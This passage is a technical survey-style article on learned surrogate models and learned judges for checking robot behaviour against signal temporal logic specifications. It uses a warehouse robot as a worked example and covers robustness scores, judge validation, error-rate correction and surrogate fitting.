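# Learned surrogate models for checking that deployed robots behave as specified

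## What is being checked, and what the learned model stands in for

A learned surrogate model is a predictor trained to replace a source of answers that takes more time or effort to use. In robotics, the question is usually whether a robot meets its specification, and the source, called the surrogate's *reference*, is a simulator, a physical trial or a person watching recordings. Engineers use the reference to evaluate a sample of robot designs, situations or recorded runs, fit the surrogate to the results, and then rely mostly on the surrogate. They compare the surrogate with the reference on new cases to find out how often it is wrong.

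The check concerns *expressed behaviour*, which is what the robot does in a run, regardless of what its program or design documents say it should do. An engineer can often work out the behaviour of a simple hand-written controller from its program, but this is much harder when the *policy*, the rule that turns the robot's observations into actions, is a deep neural network. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that such policies are hard to interpret, cope poorly with conditions unlike those of their training, and are vulnerable to adversarial inputs. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) had already judged testing and simulation alone insufficient for certifying autonomous robots, when learned policies were less prominent than they are now.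 Both surveys turn to formal methods, which begin with a *specification*, a written requirement precise enough that any recorded run either meets it or violates it.

### From a sentence to a number

Consider a robot that carries bins through a warehouse and must stay at least 0.5 m from people and reach its dock within 60 seconds. A computer cannot check this requirement yet because it doesn't specify which points to measure between, how close to the dock counts as reaching it, or whether the distance rule still applies after arrival. Suppose the operator defines one signal as the gap between the robot's outer edge and the nearest person at each moment, and another as the robot's distance from the docking point. The operator counts a distance of 0.2 m or less from the docking point as arrival, and applies both requirements for 60 seconds from dispatch.

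Signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on measured quantities over time, can now express the whole:

always[0, 60 s] (gap to nearest person ≥ 0.5 m) **and** eventually[0, 60 s] (distance to dock ≤ 0.2 m)

The operator "always" (G) requires its condition to hold at every moment of the interval, while "eventually" (F) requires it to hold at one or more moments. A third operator, "until", requires one condition to hold up to the moment when another comes true. Engineers can nest the three operators to specify sequences and responses to events. The older linear temporal logic (LTL) is built from true-or-false statements about a sequence of states. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) explain in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* that STL adds explicit time limits and applies to continuous signals.

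It also gives each run a score, called its *robustness*, which is positive if the run meets the specification and negative if the run violates it. The size of the score is the margin by which the run meets or violates the specification. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines the score as *v* − ε for a requirement that a value *v* be at least ε, and as ε − *v* for a requirement that it be at most ε. "Always" takes the smallest score in its interval, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of the two scores it joins.

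Suppose the robot comes no closer than 0.62 m to anyone and stops 0.05 m from the docking point after 48 seconds. The distance requirement scores 0.62 − 0.5 = 0.12 m, and the docking requirement scores 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 m. The run's overall score is the smaller of the two, 0.12 m.

Because this figure is calculated from minima and maxima, it depends on a single instant of the run. A robot that passes one person at 0.62 m gets the same score as one that passes forty people at that distance, and more accurate docking would not raise it. The deadline affects the score only as a cut-off, so the robot would still have scored 0.15 m for docking if it had come to rest in the same spot after 59 seconds. A second measure, time robustness, expresses how far events could shift in time before the verdict changed. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) presents it alongside the spatial measure.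 By this measure, the robot could have been delayed by about 12 seconds and still met the specification. Both margins here happen to be in metres. If the specification also limited contact force, "and" would compare metres with newtons and pick the smaller number, so an engineer has to rescale the parts first.

### When a direct check is enough

If the run is over and the log holds every quantity in the formula, a program can compute the robustness without a learned model. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues, 2024) calls this offline or post-mortem monitoring, as opposed to online monitoring, which happens while the robot operates. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) describes a tool that computes robustness both during and after a run for policies in nine simulation environments, where the exact position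 of every object is available.

Their results show why the margin is useful. On one benchmark task, a robot arm must put a packet of chocolate pudding into a basket. Two policies each left the packet slightly inside the basket, away from its middle, and the outcomes looked much the same. The benchmark counted one as a success, by 0.056 mm, and the other as a failure, by 14.9 mm. In a success rate, that pair counts as one success and one failure, the same as a perfect placement and a run in which the arm picked up the wrong object. Direct checks can also help find the cause of a failure. *RTAMT* (2025), a paper on a library of robustness monitors, reports an experiment in which a vehicle's perception, planner and controller each had their own formula. When the experimenters injected a fault into the planner, the planner's formula was violated along with the formula for the whole system.

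Checking a run against its specifications takes very little computing time. In Mensah and Kress-Gazit's measurements, evaluating the specifications took 0.49 milliseconds per control step, while the policy took 15.7 milliseconds to choose an action and the simulator took 7.2 to carry it out. Over the 520 steps of their worked example, that is about a quarter of a second for evaluating the specifications and about twelve seconds for producing the behaviour. A surrogate that saves computing time therefore does so by reducing the time needed to produce the behaviour.

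### Where a prediction has to take over

Caldas and colleagues list among the chief difficulties of robot testing large input spaces and the lack of an oracle, which is a means of telling right behaviour from wrong. Both are reasons to use a surrogate, as is a third difficulty, predicting a violation in time to prevent it.

If the warehouse robot's situation varies in six respects (load, floor grip, aisle width, sensor noise, and a person's starting point and walking speed), with ten values for each, there are a million combinations to simulate. At a minute per run, they would occupy one simulator for almost two years. Even those runs would be only a sample, because the true parameters vary continuously. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020) note in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* that proving an STL requirement for all values of such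 parameters is in general undecidable. Their method simulates a sample of parameter settings, scores each run for robustness, and fits an ordinary regression model that predicts this score directly from the parameters.

Fan and colleagues also define an ideal predictor, the δ-surrogate, whose error never exceeds δ anywhere in the parameter space. Any situation with a predicted score above δ is then certain to meet the specification. A predicted score of 0.12 m would guarantee this if δ were 0.10 m, but not if δ were 0.20 m. Because such predictors are hard to obtain, they accept an error that stays within δ with a chosen probability. They obtain this bound by conformal prediction, which turns errors on held-out runs into intervals. The guarantee holds for parameters drawn from a distribution that the user supplies. It also assumes that the same parameters always produce the same run, so anything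 unpredictable about the people in the aisle has to be included in the parameters.

Some requirements concern things that no sensor measures. Suppose the warehouse also requires the robot to give way to anyone carrying a load. No instrument on the robot measures whether a person is carrying a load or whether the robot gave way. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses reference images for such requirements. A pretrained vision model turns each camera image into a vector, and the requirement becomes a limit on the distance between the current vector and the vectors of images that show the wanted condition. In their example, the wanted condition is that a gripper is not holding an object, and the limit is 0.409. Over four time steps the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The last exceeds the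 limit by about 0.02, so the "always" requirement fails, and the last image does show the gripper holding the object. The margin is calculated as in the warehouse example, but it has no physical unit, and whether it means anything depends on how well the vision model separates the two conditions. Kapoor and colleagues test this by comparing their monitor with one that has access to the true state of the scene.

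The last difficulty is timing, because a violation can become unavoidable well before any threshold is crossed. *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems* (2025) classifies an unfinished run by its possible continuations: it has met the specification if every continuation would meet it, has violated it if none would, and is otherwise undecided. Suppose the warehouse robot is driving at 1.5 m/s towards a person standing in an aisle too narrow for swerving, and can brake at 1 m/s². It needs 1.13 m to stop. When the gap is 1.5 m, the robot still meets the 0.5 m distance requirement with a metre to spare, but it can no longer stop in time to avoid violating it. The laws of motion are enough to establish this while the person stands still. If the person may walk, the monitor also needs a forecast of their movement, which a learned predictor can supply.

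Surrogates for these purposes differ in what they predict, and therefore in what can show them to be wrong:

| The surrogate predicts | From | Its reference | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score of a design or situation | Parameters | The simulator or a physical trial, run to the end and scored | The margin for a heavier load in a narrower aisle |
| The verdict on a recording (a learned judge) | Video or other records of a run | A human judge, or a monitor with access to the true state | Whether the robot gave way |
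| The next observations (a world model) | Recent observations and the robot's next action | What the sensors in fact returned after that action | The next camera image on entering an aisle |
| A coming violation (a predictive monitor) | The run so far | How the same run turned out | An alarm before the gap falls below 0.5 m |

### The chain behind a verdict

When a surrogate passes the warehouse robot, the verdict depends on a chain: what people intended, the written specification, the score computed from measurements, the surrogate's prediction of that score, the reference to which engineers fitted the surrogate, and the physical robot in service. Any link can fail while the others hold. Errors in measurement, prediction and simulation all reduce the same 0.12 m margin, so a larger margin protects against them, but no margin helps when the specification fails to express what people wanted,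 because even a precise score then measures the wrong thing.

That first link is weaker than it looks. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, whether given STL specifications would guarantee that a team won a simple game of capture the flag. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could meet it, or that it allowed plans that lost. They were right 45% of the time. They tended to judge specifications valid, so they did well on the valid ones but were wrong more often than right on those that allowed a loss, which is the worse error for a safety check. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no significant difference. The warehouse formula is shorter than anything in that experiment, so people would presumably do better on it.

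People write specifications no better than they read them. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025) showed 35 people some packed boxes that obeyed twelve hidden rules. The participants packed boxes in the same manner, described the pattern in English, and then wrote it in a formal language for spatial relations that was new to them. Averaged over the twelve rules, their packing expressed a rule 92% of the time, their English descriptions 61%, and their formal specifications 28%. When shown an arrangement generated from their own formal specification, they mostly said it did not match what they had done. The formal specifications would no doubt improve with practice in the language, but the English descriptions needed no practice and still omitted more than a third of what the participants' packing had expressed.

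Language models can now do much of the translating, but they make mistakes. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports accuracy good enough for practical use on most of its test requirements, but for one of them the models often reversed the if-then. In the warehouse, "if a person is within 2 m, drive slowly" would become "if driving slowly, a person is within 2 m". A robot that speeds past someone satisfies the reversed version, and one that drives slowly down an empty aisle violates it. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports an "unless" that was translated as a plain "not". Sometimes the English has no single correct translation, so *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) keeps several scored readings. The warehouse sentence is ambiguous in this way. If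 a worker walks up to the docked robot after 50 seconds to unload it, the formula above records a violation that nobody intended. People may find it easier to recognise such a run than to foresee it, so *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) derives a formula by having the user label example runs.

A specification can also be wrong even when every measurement is exact. Mensah and Kress-Gazit took 47 runs that a benchmark had counted as successes at placing two mugs on two plates, and ran the policy for one more second. The goal held throughout that second in only 16 of them. In one of the others, the gripper had never let go of a mug and lifted it off the plate again. The benchmark's formula required the mugs to be in place at only one instant, but a person who wants this task done wants them to stay there.

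Even when the specification is right, poor measurement can hide a violation. If the warehouse robot logs the gap ten times a second while it and a person approach each other at 2 m/s, the true closest pass can be up to 0.1 m nearer than the smallest logged value, so the recorded 0.62 m may have been 0.52 m. With a tracking error of 5 cm, it may have been 0.47 m, which would be a violation even though the recorded score is 0.12 m. *Control of Multi-agent Systems under STL Specifications based on Prescribed Performance Observers* (2026) addresses the same problem in teams of robots that have to estimate one another's positions. Given a bound on the estimation error, the designer tightens the requirement so that the original one still holds in the worst case. Here that would mean requiring a logged gap of at least 0.65 m, and the run would fail.

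A surrogate's design can make it differ from its reference in predictable ways. In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021) replaced a simulated car's laser-based object detector with a small network that predicted the detector's output from the true positions of the objects, which cut computing time by a factor of twenty. For each real object, the network predicts whether the detector sees it and where. It can therefore reproduce the detector's failure to see a pedestrian, but not the detection of a pedestrian who isn't there. If a warehouse robot misses its 60-second docking deadline because it mistakes a coat on a hook for a person and stops, tests with such a surrogate would not reveal the failure.

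Finally, the reference may behave differently from the deployed robot. Caldas and colleagues reported in 2024 that developers preferred real-world experiments because simulators did not reproduce physical phenomena realistically enough. Physical trials can also differ from deployment, since the robot will have changed somewhat after a year of use. If worn wheels reduce braking from 1 m/s² to 0.8 m/s², the stopping distance from 1.5 m/s grows from 1.13 m to 1.41 m. This increase of 0.28 m is more than twice the margin by which the robot passed.

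## Scoring what the robot did: learned judges and how to validate them

No sensor reports that the warehouse robot has given way to someone carrying a load, that an arm has folded a cloth or that a swarm is dispersing. People can usually tell by watching a recording, but a team that tests a policy over thousands of runs can't watch them all. The team can have people label some of the recordings and use a learned judge, a model that turns a recording into a verdict, for the rest. The human labels serve as the reference for the judge's verdicts.

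### From a recording to a verdict

The easiest judge to set up is a general-purpose vision-language model, which takes images and text and replies in text. A program gives it the robot's instruction and the recording, asks whether the attempt succeeded, and reads the verdict from the reply. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested thirteen judges this way. Models that accept video received the video, and the others received 32 evenly spaced still frames. In a 60-second warehouse run, those frames are about two seconds apart, and a robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers almost 3 m between them. It could cut in front of someone and be clear again before the next frame, so the frames have to be close enough together to capture the shortest event that matters.

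A one-word reply also doesn't show how close the decision was. *TOPReward* (2026) describes a score that requires no training and is built from the probabilities a model assigns to "yes" and "no". On 279 recorded attempts from one collection, 150 of them successful, the score from the larger of two open models ranked a random success above a random failure 96.5% of the time. That figure measures only ranking. To get verdicts, an engineer still has to choose a cut-off, which may not work for another collection.

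Other judges are trained specifically to score robot runs. One design adds an output, called a success head, that gives the probability of success. *Robometer* (2026) counts a run as a success when this probability reaches 0.5. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to give each run one of five levels, from no relevant change (1) to every requirement met (5). Their main obstacle was that robot data sets consist mostly of successes. They made failures from these by changing the instruction paired with a video or by cutting the video short. For example, a recording of a robot putting a pepper into a pot is a success for that instruction, a partial success for putting the pepper on a shelf, and a failure for cleaning the pot.

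A judge can also reach a verdict without words, by using a network to convert the recording into a vector, called an embedding, and checking which other recordings have embeddings nearby. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues, 2025) used embeddings to find out what a swarm of eight small robots could do. Each robot had one sensor, which detected whether another robot was ahead, and all the robots shared a controller of four numbers: a forward speed and a turning rate for each of the two sensor readings. It is hard to tell from these numbers whether the swarm will circle, gather or disperse.

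The team simulated 6,000 randomly chosen controllers and trained a network on the unlabelled videos. The network received two copies of each video, each randomly cropped, flipped or rotated, and learned to place the two copies close together and other videos further away. A search program then evolved controllers whose videos the network placed far from all earlier ones. Each search included 5,000 controllers, and a clustering program picked ten typical examples for people to name.

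To test the embedding, Mattson and colleagues labelled 500 new videos by hand and checked whether videos with the same label lay closer together than videos with different labels. They ran the same check on five hand-written measures from earlier work, such as average speed and scatter. The embedding did better by 16 percentage points on circling and by 5 on dispersal, and equally well on gathering. The hand-written measures confused dispersal with uncoordinated movement 27% of the time. Three searches using those measures never found dispersal, while searches using the learned embedding found it about twice per search.

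The network also learned to treat mirror images as alike, so its embedding is a poor basis for checking that the swarm circles clockwise. Its input was three small grey images from the last 30 seconds of each run, so a collision that happened between images would be hard or impossible to detect.

The searches returned 30 controllers that produced coordinated behaviour, half from the embedding and half from the hand-written measures. On the physical robots, 20 of the 30 reproduced the simulated behaviour at the first attempt and 27 within three attempts. The team had first measured the robots and adjusted the simulator's speeds and friction to match. They then repeated the embedding search in a simulator without most of these adjustments. It returned 18 controllers, of which four worked on the robots at the first attempt and five within three. Two of the behaviours it found, following the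 walls and revolving as a loose crowd, never worked on the robots because they relied on robots sliding along walls or past one another without friction. The team judged success by the behaviour of the swarm as a whole, so the deployment is good evidence for the adjusted simulator but didn't test the embedding as a judge of real recordings.

### Learned predicates inside a formula

Embedding temporal logic lets engineers combine learned conditions, such as the distance limit in the previous section's gripper example, with "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, an engineer can write that a gripper holding an object must not drop it until it is over the deposit box. Each condition needs reference images, an encoder, a distance measure and a threshold. If there are several reference images, the monitor typically uses the distance to the nearest one.

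The threshold has to come from labelled runs. Kapoor and colleagues give two ways to set it. One picks the threshold with the highest F1 score, which balances the share of true cases recognised against the share of recognised cases that are true. The other, a form of conformal prediction, takes the largest distance in each calibration run among the frames where the condition held, sorts these values, and picks one near the top. With 40 calibration runs and a tolerated error of 10%, this is the 37th smallest value. The threshold then has at least a 90% chance of recognising every frame in which the condition holds in a new run, provided the new run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs.

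In a simulated driving task, the second method raised the share of goal frames recognised from 83% to 93%, but the share of recognised frames that were correct fell from 87% to 79%. Whether this makes a check safer depends on the formula. A loose threshold catches more violations when the reference images show something to avoid, such as a person directly ahead, but when they show a goal, such as the robot at its dock, it passes runs that never reached it.

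Kapoor and colleagues also tried their monitor on recordings of real robot arms, where it reached an average F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.39 for a small vision-language model from 2024. This is weak evidence because there were only five episodes and the labels came from the gripper's readings. A gripper more than half closed counted as holding something, though it may have closed on nothing.

A judge that scores well on individual frames can still give wrong verdicts on whole runs, because robustness is computed with minima and maxima, so a single frame can determine the verdict. In the gripper example, one frame was enough to violate the "always" requirement. That verdict was correct, but a shadow that made the frame appear equally far over the limit would have produced the same one. With "eventually", one frame that happens to resemble a docked robot can pass a run in which the robot never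 docked.

Suppose the warehouse judge examines ten frames a second for 60 seconds and wrongly reports a violation in one frame per thousand. If one report is enough to fail a run and these errors are independent, the judge would fail 1 − 0.999^600, or about 45%, of conforming runs. Real errors tend to cluster, since a shadow lasts for more than one frame, so fewer runs would fail. An engineer can also require a violation to persist for three frames before it counts, but this misses shorter real violations and doesn't prevent errors caused by a long-lasting shadow. To know how the errors combine, the engineer has to compare verdicts on whole runs with human labels.

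### How recent judges compare with human labels

Most earlier tests of robot judges used a single dataset, often the one that supplied the training data. Navasardyan and colleagues gathered 2,197 attempts from fourteen public sources, twelve real and two simulated, and kept the original labels. About three quarters of the failures had happened naturally. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes recognised and the share of failures recognised, so guessing scores 0.5 whatever the mix of successes and failures.

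The best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, ranging from 0.60 to 0.90 across sources that contained both successes and failures. All the judges did poorly when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole, and none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks. The evidence in such cases can be a few dozen pixels in a picture of the whole workspace. Having the model first pick out the relevant region and then judge a cropped recording raised its average from 0.773 to 0.797. The crop corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote of the three best judges raised the score about as much, at three times the cost.

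These figures give the warehouse operator reason for caution, but they can't serve as an estimate because every recording shows arms at a tabletop and none shows a mobile robot. The best judge also dates from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

Training a model specifically to detect failures did not help in this comparison. All five specialised judges scored below the general models they were built from, although the difference was negligible for two of them. One of the five, RoboReward-8B, scored 0.62, compared with 0.68 for its base model. But on Lee and colleagues' own benchmark of 2,831 episodes, RoboReward-8B ranked first of 22 models, with an average error of 0.67 levels, compared with 0.89 for its base model.

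Part of the explanation may be that average error treats all one-level mistakes alike. Giving a run level 3 when it deserves 2 counts as much as giving it 5 when it deserves 4, but only the latter turns a near miss into a pass. The failures in the benchmark matter too, since many came from the same relabelling and cutting that produced the training data. When Lee and colleagues trained a smaller version of the judge without these manufactured failures, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 on the whole benchmark but barely changed on the part where robots had failed naturally (0.81 with them, 0.80 without). They conclude that manufactured failures teach a model to cope with a wider range of robots and scenes. That may be right, as the natural failures all came from one type of robot, but the results don't show that manufactured failures help a judge recognise natural ones.

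Judges also differ in which mistakes they make. Navasardyan and colleagues read a sample of one model's reasoning and found that it tended to judge doubtful cases as successes. In one recording, an apple fell outside a bowl, but the model reported that the apple was clearly visible inside it. They followed no fixed procedure and claim no statistical support for the finding, but *Robometer* reports the same tendency in another model, GPT-5-mini. On unfamiliar robot data, GPT-5-mini flagged none of the successes as failures and caught very few of the actual failures.

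RoboFAC-7B, one of the specialised judges, has the opposite problem. On a balanced set of 60 attempts, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Its developers had reported an accuracy of 80.6%, but on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. A judge that always output "failure" would have done about as well on both sets, so a single accuracy figure can't distinguish such a judge from a useful one.

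If a team trains a robot on a judge's verdicts, the judge's mistakes carry over to the robot. Lee and colleagues trained a real arm on two tasks, with rewards from people or from a model. The arm's success rates started at 5% and 10%. They rose to 75% and 90% with human rewards, to 50% and 80% with RoboReward-8B, and to 10% and 45% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which had a larger error than RoboReward-8B on their benchmark. Each rate comes from 20 trials. A policy trained this way may also have learned to do things its judge overlooks, so the final check should use human labels or a different judge.

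### Validating a judge on the runs it will score

The operator of the warehouse robot can't take an error rate from any of these benchmarks and has to measure it. First, people label a random sample of the robot's own runs before they know the judge's verdict. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, annotators were asked only to confirm a proposed label, and the team discarded every example they did not confirm. This removes mistakes, but it may also remove difficult runs, and people find it easier to accept a proposed answer than to reach a different one. Navasardyan and colleagues also left out several middle categories, such as "suboptimal" and "partial progress", because a yes-or-no label did not fit them. A robot in service will produce such runs, and its judge has to give a verdict on them.

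At least two people should label the same runs, since a judge can hardly agree with its labellers more consistently than they agree with each other. Suppose two people each label 200 warehouse runs and each find ten violations, but only seven of these are the same runs. They agree on 194 of the 200, or 97%, but two people who each picked ten runs at random would agree on about 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, counts only the agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.97 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.68, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Of the 13 runs that either person called a violation, they disagreed on six. The likely cause is an unclear requirement, such as one that doesn't specify whether a robot has given way if it slows down but still crosses in front of a person. The operator has to settle such cases in writing before anyone can say whether the judge is right.

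The comparison should then produce two rates: the share of violations that the judge misses and the share of conforming runs that it wrongly flags. The miss rate is hard to measure when violations are rare. If the 200 labelled runs contain ten violations and the judge catches eight, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%. Catching 80 out of 100 would narrow the interval to about 71% to 87%, but at the same violation rate, finding 100 violations would mean labelling about 2,000 runs. Labelling only the runs that the judge flagged would leave out every violation it missed. Staged violations can provide more examples, although Navasardyan and colleagues point out that failures in ordinary operation are often less conspicuous than deliberate ones.

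A judge should be tested separately on near misses, because it can do well on obvious cases and poorly on those where a verdict is most needed. In *Robometer*'s comparison, the smaller RoboReward model was better than GPT-5-mini at catching failures, but it still confused many suboptimal runs with successes. For the give-way requirement, useful near misses would include a robot that brakes late and stops in the person's path, one that stops for a pallet just as a person happens to pass, and one that yields to a person with empty hands but not to the next person, who is carrying a box. Pairs of recordings that differ in only one such detail can show whether the judge responds to what the requirement is about.

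All of these measurements apply only to the robot, camera, site and judge with which they were made. Guardian, another specialised judge, came close to its published accuracy on the two data sets its developers had released, but it averaged 0.60 on the other eleven, below its base model's 0.64. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5's average error was 0.28 levels on one data set and 1.37 on another. Navasardyan and colleagues found that the same judge did well on some recordings of one class of arm and badly on others, so a similar robot does not guarantee a similar error rate. A new camera position in the warehouse therefore requires new labels, as does video generated by a world model, which is likely to contain faults that no camera produces.

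### Correcting the count

Once both rates are known, the operator can correct the judge's total. Suppose that the warehouse robot makes 1,000 runs, of which 50 violate the give-way requirement, and that the judge catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of conforming runs:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Conforming runs | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

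The judge flagged 59 violations, close to the true count of 50, but only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out. It missed 10 violations and wrongly flagged 19 conforming runs. These errors would cancel exactly if about 9% of the runs were violations, and the count becomes less accurate as the rate moves away from that in either direction. If the operator improved the robot so that only 10 runs in 1,000 were violations, the same judge would flag about 28, making a fivefold improvement look like a twofold one.

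The correction follows from how the reported share comes about. If *q* is the true share of violations, *s* the share of violations caught and *f* the share of conforming runs wrongly flagged, then the reported share is *sq* + *f*(1 − *q*). Solving for *q* gives

*q* = (reported share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (0.059 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.05

which is the true figure of 50 in 1,000. The 28 flags after the improvement would likewise give about 1%.

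The estimate is accurate only if the two rates are. When violations are rare, the false-alarm rate matters most, because it applies to almost all the runs. If the true rate were 2% but the operator believed it was 1%, the same 59 flags would give an estimate of 6.2%. If the operator believed it was 3%, the estimate would be 3.8%. The correction also divides any error in the reported share by *s* − *f*, so a weak judge magnifies the error more. This divisor is 0.78 for the warehouse judge but only 0.07 for RoboFAC-7B on its 60 balanced attempts, where an error of one percentage point in the reported share would shift the estimate by 15 points.

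The warehouse judge, with a balanced accuracy of 0.89, is better than any that Navasardyan and colleagues tested. A judge at 0.77 that was equally good at recognising violations and conforming runs would flag about 257 of the 1,000 runs, of which only about 38 would be real violations. The correction would still recover the total number of violations if the rates were exact, but the flags would be little help in finding the runs that went wrong.

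Even with the better judge, the correction doesn't identify the ten missed violations, which are somewhere among the 941 runs that passed. People can watch the 59 flagged runs to separate real violations from false alarms. If every missed violation matters, the operator can choose a cut-off that flags more runs. At a setting that caught 95% of violations and wrongly flagged 10% of conforming runs, people would have to watch about 143 recordings, and the judge would still miss two or three violations. Finding those takes evidence other than the judge's verdict, such as position logs or human checks of a random sample of passed runs.

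## Fitting a predictor on sampled designs and testing it on unsampled ones

Once the warehouse operator can score a run, an engineer can simulate a few hundred designs and fit a predictor that estimates the margin for all the others. A "design" is any combination of settings that the engineer can vary, for the robot or its surroundings. For example, the robot may have kept its distance with 30 kg in a 2 m aisle, and the operator wants to know whether it would with 35 kg in a narrower one. The estimate depends on which designs the engineer simulated and how the predictor interpolates between them.

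### Choosing what to simulate

Drawing settings at random is the simplest plan, but it leaves gaps. If the dangerous combinations of load, speed and aisle width make up 1% of the space, 200 random runs have a 13% chance of missing them all. Space-filling plans leave smaller gaps. A Latin hypercube divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are runs and uses each slice once, and a Sobol sequence spreads successive points evenly. Neither helps much with many parameters. The warehouse robot has six, so 200 evenly spread runs are only as dense as a grid with about 2.4 values per parameter.

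With an adaptive plan, the engineer fits a predictor to a small space-filling sample, then runs the next simulation where the predictor seems least reliable. This can save many runs, but the chosen runs cluster in difficult regions, so the average error over them differs from the average error over all designs. The engineer needs a separate random sample to measure the average error over all designs.

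These plans assume that any combination of settings can occur. Some surrogates instead predict a robot's next state from its current state and action, and a walking robot passes through only a small part of the full range of joint positions and speeds. In *Building surrogate models using trajectories of agents trained by Reinforcement Learning*, Cestero, Quartulli and Restelli (2025) therefore collected data from simulated robots controlled by three agents: one acting at random, an expert trained on the task, and an explorer trained to visit as wide a range of states as possible. They fitted surrogates to data from each agent, from a mixture of all three, and from plans that sampled the state space directly, then tested every surrogate on the data from every source. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the test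 data's average, and negative for worse ones. The table gives averages over all the test sets.

| Source of training data | Cart balancing a pole | Two-legged runner | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol sequence | 0.98 | below −1 | below −1 |
| Mixture of the three agents | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Exploring agent | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Random agent | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Expert agent | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

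The cart's state has only four variables, so a space-filling plan can cover it. The expert agent keeps the pole upright with very small movements, so its data cover little else. On the legged robots, surrogates trained on evenly spread states failed badly, while those trained on movement data did moderately well. The mixture had an advantage because several test sets came from the same agents as its training data. But exploration clearly helped, since removing the exploring agent's data lowered the mixture's average on the four-legged robot from 0.57 to 0.43.

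Even 0.57 is too low for a surrogate that replaces a simulator over a whole run, because each step's error feeds into the next. Trajectory data also go out of date when a team retrains the policy, since the robot then passes through different states.

### Choosing the model

A polynomial needs few simulation runs and gives a formula an engineer can inspect, but it fits only simple relationships. *Generalized Task-Driven Design of Soft Robots via Reduced-Order FEM-based Surrogate Modeling* (Yao, Howard and Maiolino, 2026) fitted surrogates to a finite-element simulation, a slow method that divides a soft actuator into many small pieces. For an inflatable bellows that extends in a straight line, linear fits to its stiffness were off by at most about 8%. For a bellows that bends around an internal constraint, polynomials up to the third order had maximum errors of 19% to 24% of the stiffness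 range.

They switched to a small neural network for that actuator. A network can fit more complicated relationships than a polynomial, but it takes longer to evaluate, and Yao and colleagues warn that its output may be less predictable just outside the range of its training data. It also gives no measure of uncertainty. One remedy is to train several networks and use the spread of their outputs as that measure, but this multiplies the computation needed for training.

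A Gaussian process supplies a prediction and an uncertainty together. It starts from the assumption that similar designs have similar scores, and a function called the kernel states how quickly the similarity fades with distance. For a new design, the two outputs are

prediction = **k**ᵀ K⁻¹ **y**  and  variance = *k*₀ − **k**ᵀ K⁻¹ **k**

where **y** lists the scores of the simulated designs, measured from the average score, K holds the kernel's value for every pair of simulated designs, **k** holds its value for the new design paired with each simulated one, and *k*₀ is the variance before any simulation.

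Suppose the warehouse robot's margin averages 0.12 m, with a standard deviation of 0.10 m across loads, and that the similarity between two loads *d* kilograms apart is exp(−*d*²/200). A single simulated run at 20 kg gives a margin of 0.22 m, which is 0.10 m above average. At 25 kg the similarity is 0.88, so the prediction is 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.10 = 0.21 m, with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. At 40 kg the similarity is only 0.14, so the prediction is 0.13 m, with a standard deviation of almost 0.10 m. The run therefore provides almost no information about the margin at 40 kg.

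The formula for the variance, unlike the one for the prediction, does not include the scores **y**. Once the engineer has fixed the kernel, the variance depends only on where the runs are, so it is small between two neighbouring runs even if one passed comfortably and the other ended in a collision. Large data sets are also difficult, because K has a row and a column for every run. Cestero and colleagues stopped adding points to their Gaussian process after 300 because the training time was rising steeply, while their other models used 100,000 samples.

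### Adaptive experiments on a robot arm

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2021) combine these parts in *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers*. Given a controller, an STL specification and a range of environments, their method selects which environments to simulate when there is time for only a few hundred runs. It treats the controller and simulator as black boxes, so it also works for learned policies.

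The method begins with 50 runs spread evenly over the permitted environments, scores each run for robustness, and fits a Gaussian process to the scores. To find out where the fit is poor, the program removes one run at a time, refits the model without it, and predicts the missing score. It can't do this for environments that it hasn't simulated, so it assigns each of those the squared error *e*² of the nearest simulated one. This assumes that errors are similar in neighbouring environments, which Innes and Ramamoorthy call a strong assumption. The program then simulates the candidate with the highest value of

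α *e*² + (1 − α) *s*²

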